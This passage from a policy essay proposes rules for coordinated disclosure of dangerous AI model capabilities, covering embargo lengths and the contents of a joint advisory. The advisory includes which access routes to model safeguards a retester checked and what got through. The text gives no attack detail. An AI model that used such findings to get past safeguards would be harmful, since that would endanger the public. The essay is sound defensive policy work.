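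A fixed limit prevents a developer that never finishes its safeguards from keeping the finding secret forever. Limits in software security vary. The security company VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives vendors 120 days with no extensions, or seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. CPANSec (2026), which handles security for the Perl programming language's library archive, cut its default embargo from 28 days to 14. It reasoned that AI tools now find vulnerabilities so easily that a long embargo mainly keeps users uninformed.

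The same reasoning applies to capabilities, because other developers will reach them too. Epoch AI's shortest estimate put open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones. A 90-day limit, with at most one 30-day extension, would expire by about that point. The limit should be shorter if several developers are close to the capability, and longer only if every participant agrees that the capability is a genuine surprise.

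The hardest of these decisions is whether to publish at the time limit when an unprotected model is still on the market. The finder could publish a general advisory that names nobody and give the late developer's name to a government authority that can act on it. For a model on sale in the EU, that would be the AI Office.

### What the joint advisory should contain

A software notice is usually short. CNCF TAG Security's *Notice of Embargo*, a template for private warnings about cloud software, includes a summary of two or three sentences, an identifying number, the affected versions, a severity rating and an attack scenario. A joint advisory about AI models can use most of this, but it should leave out the attack scenario and give one severity rating for the whole group of models.

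The advisory should contain:

- a description of the capability in general terms, with the threshold the finder used and what the test did not measure
- each model version tested, with the date and one of the three entries: shown, not shown after stated effort, or untested
- the access routes that the retester checked, the number of attempts and hours, and what got through
- any misuse that the participants know about, or a statement that they know of none
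- what other people should do, addressed separately to other developers, companies that build on the models, and the defenders who would face an attack
- a short statement from each developer, including any disagreement with the finding
- a list of what the participants have withheld, and how a qualified researcher can apply to see it
- a timeline showing when the finder told each developer and government, and when each replied
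- a contact address and the date of the next review

A timeline like this would have answered most of the questions about Irregular's clients.

The advisory should name all the affected developers or none of them. Listing only the six that have passed a retest could still expose the seventh, whose model is unprotected, because anyone who knows the main companies could work out which one is missing. If the advisory names none, a later version should add the names once the last developer has passed.

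Somebody has to keep the advisory up to date after publication, because a new model version can undo a safeguard that worked on publication day. The retester should run a short version of the test on the review date and publish the result in the same place as the advisory, even if nothing has changed.
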